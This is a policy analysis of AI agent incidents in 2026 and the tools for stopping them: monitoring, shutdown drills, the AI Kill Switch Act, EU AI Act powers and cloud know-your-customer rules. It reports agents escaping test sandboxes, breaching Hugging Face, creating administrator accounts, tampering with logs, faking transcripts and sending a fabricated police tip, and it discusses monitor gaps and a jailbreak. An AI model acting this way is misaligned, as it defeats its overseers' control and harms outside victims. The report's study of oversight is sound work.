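None of these barriers is perfect, so operators need to notice when one fails. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the machine and the network. They also suggest placing "canaries", decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch, so that any contact with one raises an alarm. Agents should have no access to the monitors or the logs. Logs should carry time stamps, resist tampering, and be complete enough for an investigator to reconstruct what each agent did.

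The July agents' behavior gave good reason for these precautions. Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were faked. An investigator who relied on the agents' own account would have been misled in those cases. Records made by a separate system, such as the network gateway, are much harder for an agent to fake, although an agent with administrator access to that system might still manage it.

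Monitoring can also miss activity that it doesn't cover. OpenAI says in a separate post that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its leading training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered all training and inference. It has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved these monitors after studying the incident, so they should do well on it and may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

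Monitoring widely is expensive. TechSpot reported estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the models being monitored, or about one extra GPU for every five. Companies that compete on speed and price therefore have a reason to monitor only the work they think is dangerous, and in July OpenAI misjudged which work that was.

An alert helps only if something stops as a result. In June a person saw the alert, understood much of what was happening and let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed the default. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent, and if staff cannot conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. The agencies go further and recommend that operators automatically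 shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, and have a shutdown policy for when the monitors themselves fail.

Automatic stopping limits how much an agent can do after someone detects it, and people may be too slow to stop it by hand. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also said isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has many tools and connected services. OpenAI's responders encountered this problem on 20 July when, besides stopping the tests, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 repositories that carried the agents' messages.

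The opposite risk is that the system stops work too often. If most automatic stops are false alarms, researchers lose days of computing and have a strong incentive to loosen the triggers. No developer has published a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool that reportedly halts AI activity at the company in 35 seconds. That figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem and does not account for jobs already running or actions that agents have already taken. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Spread evenly over three days, that would be about 240 events an hour, or two or three in 35 seconds. Stopping the agents immediately rather than in 35 seconds would therefore have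 made almost no difference, whereas detecting them on 8 July would have prevented the entire break-in. Control Room addresses a real weakness, since OpenAI took until 29 July to finish shutting down the research model's family, but slow stopping was not the main reason Hugging Face was harmed.

Before agents resume work, the agencies want operators to rebuild the affected systems from verified versions, confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and stopping tools all work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. Senior leaders should then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's restart in July shows why a replay is not enough. The company rebuilt the compromised service, closed the routes that the agents had used and resumed its tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different, previously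 unknown flaw. The new controls would probably have blocked a replay of the June attack, so the replay would not have stopped OpenAI from restarting.

A stricter check would let capable agents attack the rebuilt environment before real work resumes. The agencies recommend testing controls with people and AI systems, but only where an agent that goes beyond the test could not harm critical systems. This condition is hard to meet because testing the new sandbox safely requires another sandbox that is already reliable.

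Rebuilding the machines also does not change the model. The agents that set up the new message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. That training is an obvious possible cause of the later behaviour, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, though OpenAI does not claim that it was the cause. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning that a repair should neither reinforce the behaviour behind an incident nor teach the model to hide it. This could sometimes mean discarding weeks of training and returning to an earlier checkpoint, which costs far more than replacing a server.

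### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Agents from developers other than OpenAI also went beyond their tests. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. The victims included a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious software package, as well as Australia's Medicare portal. The co-founder thinks the true total is probably over 80. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers, though its list also includes agents that faked results. The counts use different definitions and depend on what companies notice and choose to disclose, so they cannot show which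 developer contains its agents best.

Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause than OpenAI's, and no agent had to find an unknown flaw. The company mainly blamed its harness and operational failures. Its test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the instructions described the test as an offline simulation. This gave the models a false reason to treat real companies as practice targets. A simple check before the test, such as trying to load an outside website, would have revealed the connection.

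This kind of failure is easier to prevent because engineers can put a connection test on a checklist. It is also easier to repeat, because with every new partner, contract or test environment, each team may assume that the other has closed the connection. Independent auditors, whom the agencies recommend, would be well placed to catch such mistakes because they have less reason to share the teams' assumptions.

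Detection was slow elsewhere too. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the company did not notice for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The Philadelphia delay is especially telling because the tip was visible to the police, who could have asked about it. Subtler actions may take longer to detect or may never be detected.

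### Which conditions held

The five conditions for a stop order held to very different degrees in July. OpenAI was an identifiable company with full power over its models, so a regulator could have sent it an order. But Hugging Face, the victim, did not know the models were OpenAI's until 20 July, so before then a regulator who had heard only from Hugging Face would not have known where to send one. OpenAI also knew where its models were, but only the investigation revealed the outside accounts where agents kept files and tools.

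OpenAI could stop nearly every copy because the agents depended on inference it controlled. The checkpoint that staff found on 29 July, six days after they had reported that the whole family was shut down, shows that even a willing developer can lose track of its own copies. The delay appears to have done no further harm, but it could matter a great deal with a more dangerous model or one that was actively hiding.

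The disruption from stopping was tolerable. The research model had no customers, OpenAI reported no effect on its products, and no hospital or utility lost service as a result. The company did pause some training for two weeks, and it kept a significant number of other jobs on hold until it could move them to stricter environments.

Timely detection was the condition that failed in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cases. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by stopping its tests on 27 June, or by keeping them stopped after 5 July, and a regulator with the power to order this could also have prevented it. But the regulator would have needed to know about the alerts, and OpenAI did not publicly disclose the incident until 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

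## Shutdown orders and the laws that would authorise them

A regulator who had heard about OpenAI's alerts in June or July 2026 would still have needed the legal power to act on them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* notes that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, leaving it to state laws and general statutes. A few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had nevertheless used a law written for exports to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

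### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June.

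Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of the next day. Officials talked to Anthropic for hours that morning but could not persuade it to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

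After persuasion and a verbal deadline had failed all day, a binding letter worked in under five hours. This is only one case, but it shows that a developer that controls access to the model and has something to lose may obey an order the same evening, even if it thinks the order is wrong.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own staff, access to the models. It did not tell the company to stop running them, but Anthropic complied by cutting off every customer. Customers could still switch to its other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) indicates that customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds lost it too. Anthropic kept the weights, and the reported terms left its American employees free to use the models. The government had ended public access, but an emergency involving a runaway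 agent would require halting inference itself.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a particular firm to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

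Mayer Brown considers the use of these powers novel. The department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no software or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

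No court decided whether the government's argument was valid. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore use the same argument again, and the next company will not know whether a court would accept it.

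The order ended by negotiation. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after withdrawing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter on requests, that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing.

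Outsiders still cannot tell whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and a security executive who read Amazon's report told Axios that the response went far beyond what the report contained. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter gave no reasons against which to check its claim. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive for the order, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

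### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). A kill switch here means a maintained technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system on command. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would operate the switch and the government would have no direct control over it.

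The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the June order, in which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the bill's draft is dated 13 July, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed anything, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

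**Who is covered.** Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company has duties only if it passes three tests:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

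The system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million to develop, at current US cloud prices. The bill exempts anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

These thresholds single out the few firms with the most capable models, but they could quickly become outdated. A new company whose first model succeeds in January would have no duties until the following year. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes $300 million of computing today would take only $100 million next year and would no longer be covered. The bill would address this by requiring CISA, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security, to update both definitions annually. CISA could lower the thresholds but could not remove the non-commercial exemption.

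CISA would have to write rules within 90 days requiring each company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing inference, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Anthropic had no such range of responses in June, because the only demand it faced concerned its users' nationality.

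**What triggers an order.** The Secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, which means one of the following:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
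- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

Only the second of these requires any harm. Read literally, the last could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The limit on the Secretary is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

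In another respect, the triggers are too narrow. They exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the law did not apply. Congress could fix this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

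The bill also fits the June case poorly. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, and a jailbreak that researchers demonstrated but nobody used for harm probably does not count as one. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill's text mentions credible risk only in describing the graduated measures that CISA should consider for its rules.

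Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If that duty had applied to OpenAI's tests, and the period had begun when staff noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, the report would have been due around 10 June, four weeks before the agents got out again. Counting from the 27 June alert, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. Counting from 5 July, it would have been due a week after the break-in ended. The 15-day period is long compared with the three-day attack, and it begins only when the company is aware of an incident.

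The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". CISA would verify compliance through audits, data or an inspection. Keeping the weights helps investigators and avoids having to prove deletion, but somebody could restart the model.

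A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and offers no compensation for a mistaken one.

Under the bill, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's covered revenue in 25 days. The fine is weaker against a bigger firm. One that earns $20 billion a year from its models takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and keep well over half. The bill also allows the Attorney General to bring a civil suit, which would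 be a stronger measure against a firm of that size.

**Open weights.** The bill mentions releasing weights only once, as a factor for CISA to consider when it updates the definitions. A developer that gives its weights away and sells no access has no duties under the bill. One that also sells $500 million of access must be able to "stop inference" of the model, but the bill does not specify whether this includes copies on other people's computers. If it did, no such developer could comply, and the bill would in effect forbid large commercial firms to publish weights. The requirement probably excludes those copies, since nothing else in the text suggests a ban on publication. A large cloud company that sells access to another developer's open-weight model could also have duties, because the definition depends on who operates the system.

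### The Senate's version and the prospects of both

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act in September. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to install a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and to software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

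Kennedy's bill would probably have changed little in July. OpenAI could already stop its models, but the people authorised to do so did not know enough to act. A law that leaves the decision with the company helps only if the company has no working shutdown switch. The advantage of such a law is that it gives officials no new power to abuse.

Neither bill looked close to becoming law. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three AI proposals in Congress, none with a timetable for a vote. They included a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

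### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act already addresses part of this problem. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models, which companies use to build chatbots and agents. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

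Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that build on one another. The Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, then gain access to a model to evaluate it under Article 92. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

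The Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent developers of some of the most advanced models binding questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. More than 30 other companies received questions about their training data. The monitoring questions could help with the condition that failed in July, because a regulator that knows how a company handles alerts can object before one goes unanswered.

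This procedure suits a persistent weakness better than an emergency. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not attach that condition to restriction or withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission might be able to act faster in a crisis. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

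The Commission would also have to be willing to confront Washington, since most of the leading developers are American. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An order to withdraw an American model could bring a similar response.

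### How far each order reaches

| Instrument | Developer-hosted | Partner-hosted | Freely held | Self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Can halt inference, if the company meets the thresholds and the incident did not happen in a test | Reaches partners that meet the revenue test, and others only through the developer | Reaches large commercial hosts only | No operator to order |
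| AI Emergency Button Act (proposed) | Works if the company decides to act | Depends on who controls the switch | A holder can remove the switch | No operator to press it |
| EU powers | Can end access on the European market, but not inference elsewhere | Can end European access through the provider | Can end the provider's own distribution, but not existing copies | No provider in control |
| US export controls | Can end foreign access, and in June ended everyone's | Can restrict foreign partners | Can restrict further transfers by known holders | No exporter to address |

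The American instruments are strongest against an agent that acts on distant networks while its model stays on the developer's machines. An order to halt inference would stop such an agent, but withdrawing the model from the European market might not. If a customer outside Europe were using an agent to attack a hospital in Lyon, withdrawal would cut off European users and leave the agent running. Withdrawal also would not have stopped OpenAI's research model, which had no customers.

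The House bill has a gap where a partner hosts the model. A defence ministry that runs a model on a closed network for its own staff would not be a covered entity, because it offers no service to outsiders and earns nothing from the model. The developer would be covered, but it might have no connection to that network. In that case, it could not comply with an order from the Secretary to stop the ministry's copy unless its contract with the ministry gave it a means of doing so.

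None of these laws can recall weights that are freely available, and anyone who holds a copy can run it without the developer's kill switch. If a model is stolen, an export order could still deter a known company from passing the file on, but it is less likely to deter the thief, who has already broken a more serious law. If a system can sustain itself, an order could at most require the original developer to preserve its own copy and help defenders study it.

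The House bill would also be hard to enforce against some foreign developers. Its duties are not limited to American companies, and it lets CISA investigate abroad where other law permits, but a fine would have little effect on a company with no American assets or customers. Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they do not cover a model built and run in China. The EU's approach works on foreign companies as long as they want European customers. Stopping a developer that serves only its home market would require its own government's cooperation.

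### Who decides, and what happens when they are wrong

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a federal shutdown power is unlikely to solve a cyber emergency and "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The events of June give this objection some force. Officials acted within a day of hearing from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, and gave no public reasons. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime in which companies would not dare to defy the White House. On the day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5, another developer released new models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

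But the events of June also show that officials can shut down a model without a shutdown law, so refusing to pass one does not remove the danger of misuse. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The House bill comes closer to that than the export letter did, because it requires a specific finding, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court. Hoefer's concern that single enforcement decisions accumulate into a rule nobody has debated is also an argument for a statute.

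The bill would leave the export powers in place, so an administration that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could go back to using those powers. The bill also offers weak protection against a mistaken order. The internal appeal could take a week, after which the order would remain in force until the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened. If orders lapsed after seven days unless a judge renewed them, officials could act quickly but would have to produce evidence soon afterwards.

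Thierer's other objection is that a legal minimum creates "a sort of false baseline of safety", and that companies stop improving once they meet it. This can happen, but competition without a minimum had not produced good detection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took weeks or months to notice or confirm incidents involving their own models in 2026.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be able to switch off AI inside business software. Both probably need a switch, because the vendor can halt the model for everyone and the customer knows which of its services cannot stop without warning. Paul's worry about prescriptions also applies here. A small medical-software firm would have no duties under the House bill, but without a fallback, its product would fail if the model it relies on were shut down. That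 disruption may make officials reluctant to order a shutdown.

Experts asked about mandatory rules of this kind were mostly doubtful. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study by RAND, an American research institute, in which 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measure for reducing the chance of a catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds so that its members can reconsider. It ran for three rounds in January and February 2025.

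The panel rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. It thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and over successive rounds it became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories.

The stalled bills in Congress are consistent with that forecast, but the study is weak evidence about whether shutdown orders work. The panel was small and entirely American, and it finished more than a year before the June order, the July break-in and the start of European enforcement. Its ratings combine desirability with feasibility, so a low score may reflect only doubt that Congress would pass the measure. Agreement can grow over several rounds because people hear better arguments, but also because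 they conform to the group. The panel was also asked how to give developers better incentives beforehand, not whether an official can halt a system that is already causing harm.

Disclosure, which the panel prefers, is also useful to those who favour shutdown orders, because an official can only order a stop after hearing about a problem. RAND recommends a legal safe harbour for researchers, which would make it safer for outsiders to report problems.

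### Proving that a stop works

The House bill would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but it provides for verification only after an emergency order, so a company could discover during the emergency that its switch does not work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer access any system and have stopped all activity. An agent may still have working tools after replying that it has stopped, so the organisation has to check its access and activity directly.

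The drill has to include agents working together. If an operator stops one agent, another may pick up its task or may hold passwords the first one shared. A drill that only measured how fast inference halted would have missed the administrator accounts and file stores that OpenAI had to close in July. The 35 seconds reported for OpenAI's Control Room has the same limitation. The June order was an unplanned, simpler test. It showed that Anthropic could withdraw a public service in an evening, but not how long it would take to stop agents already at work.

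A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If 20 independent drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. A company could automate that many drills for routine stops, but each would have to resemble a real emergency, including agents that are partway through a task and have some reason to continue. Full shutdowns of a live service are too disruptive to repeat 300 times. CISA could instead require frequent drills on small groups of agents and an occasional full shutdown. The bill would allow this because it leaves the details of the capability to CISA's rules.

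## Cloud accounts, credentials and agent identity as points of control

A thief who runs a stolen model on rented servers can ignore the developer, but the company that owns the servers can still switch them off. It can do this without the developer's permission, a copy of the weights, or knowing which model is running. Whoever issues passwords and access keys has a similar power. A hospital that cancels an agent's login can keep the agent out of its records wherever the model runs.

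Cloud providers supply the computing resources that an AI system needs in order to act, and credential issuers supply its access. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources that rogue agents need, because a powerful system runs across many computers and cannot be switched off at a single point. Once people can freely hold copies of a model, its resources and access may be all that anyone can cut off.

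### What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud provider learns about a customer in stages. At sign-up it gets a name, an email address, payment details and an IP address. It may ask for identity documents or simply charge a card. When the customer orders machines, the provider learns which chips they want, how many, and for how long. While the machines run, it can measure how busy the processors are, how much data moves in and out, and where the data goes.

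The cloud provider doesn't normally see content such as files, prompts and the model's answers. It controls the physical machines and could often read this material, but contracts and privacy law restrict it from doing so, and customers encrypt much of their data. Some newer chips also keep data encrypted in memory while they process it, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading it.

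The provider can make rough guesses from what it does see. A customer who copies a 1 TB file onto an eight-GPU server and keeps the GPUs busy for a month is probably running a large language model. The provider can't tell from this whether the model is stolen, or whether it is helping shoppers or attacking a power company. The provider can learn little from the volume of traffic, because text takes up little space. Models handle text in tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and an English token averages about four characters. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second therefore produces about 200 bytes a second, less than a phone call. The destinations are more informative, since few honest customers contact the login pages of thousands of strangers.

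A provider sees more when it runs the model itself and sells access to it, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. Requests then pass through the provider's own software, which can filter them if the contract allows.

If something looks wrong, the cloud provider can refuse to open an account or to sell scarce chips to somebody who won't prove their identity. It can limit an existing customer to a few GPUs or a low monthly bill, or suspend the account and stop its machines. It can also preserve evidence by copying the disks and keeping records of logins, payments and connections, which may help investigators find the person responsible or other copies of the AI system.

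If the provider blocks a server's network connection before switching it off, the agent can't reach anything else while staff copy the server's memory. Switching the server off erases that memory, which may hold encryption keys and a record of what the agent was doing.

A cloud provider is a good recipient for a stop order. It knows where its machines are, and suspending one customer is usually much less disruptive than halting a model for everybody. But it can stop only the copies running on those machines, and it may not detect a problem until a victim complains.

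*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 methods of governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that 15 already have commercial components in use at a major provider. This rating covers whether the components exist, not whether they would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attacker. In Ansari's analysis, the methods are effective only if the host cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, and none is adequate against a capable state that hosts the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can also remove safeguards inside it, although controls outside the model, such as account limits, may remain in place.

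The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more conservative on the other two.

### Know-your-customer rules and the 2024 proposal

Know-your-customer rules require a provider to verify its customers' identities and to keep or report that information. Banks have long had such duties to guard against money laundering. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers could do a similar job for AI. Ansari summarises the four roles they envisaged for providers as securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers were doing and enforcing the rules.

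On 29 January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule based partly on an executive order that President Trump issued in 2021. It would have required American companies that rent out servers, storage and networks to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any transaction with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), the companies would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers.

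Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists it only as proposed. The government has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that Commerce's agenda in September 2025 included a proposed rule on the security of cloud computing services.

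### Why a training threshold misses a running model

Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign customer who rented servers to run a stolen model would have had to prove their identity. But the provider would have had no training run to report, because the model would already have been trained.

Other AI rules have the same gap. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The revoked US executive order required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari finds that neither threshold creates any duties for inference.

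Lowering the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold wouldn't solve this, because a threshold low enough to notice a single agent would also cover a huge number of harmless customers. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An agent that reads and writes 1,000 tokens a second, which is a generous assumption, would process about 3 × 10¹⁰ tokens in a year and use roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. About 16,000 such agents would have to run for a year to use 10²⁶ FLOP.

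Developers can also use less training compute and make up for it at inference, by having the model reason for longer or produce many answers and select the best. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference. The second model would fall below both thresholds. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, which seems right, but they can't be used to find where a finished model is running.

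### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, instead counts the chips that a customer can use. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

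The rule doesn't depend on a training run, so it can also cover a customer who only runs models. It applies as well if a data centre supplies models to the restricted companies or trains models for them (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a TechCrunch figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. At eight chips per server, that is 93 full servers, each able to hold a copy of a large model. At $3 per chip per hour, a restricted company could spend about $1.6 million a month without reaching the threshold. The threshold is low for a rule about training frontier models but much too high to catch one escaped copy.

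The rule's know-your-customer component falls first on the companies that supply the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that computing sold through intermediaries also counts, so operators may need to investigate their customers' customers. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

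BIS (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing export restrictions by renting computing in third countries, which is a different problem from stopping a dangerous system. The rule would not cover a French criminal who ran a stolen model on a server in Canada, and its licensing duties don't give officials a quick way to have an account suspended. The records could still help investigators find out who rented a particular machine.

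The rule may not survive a legal challenge, because it departs from the department's earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give it authority over remote access. A company that sued could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that authority.

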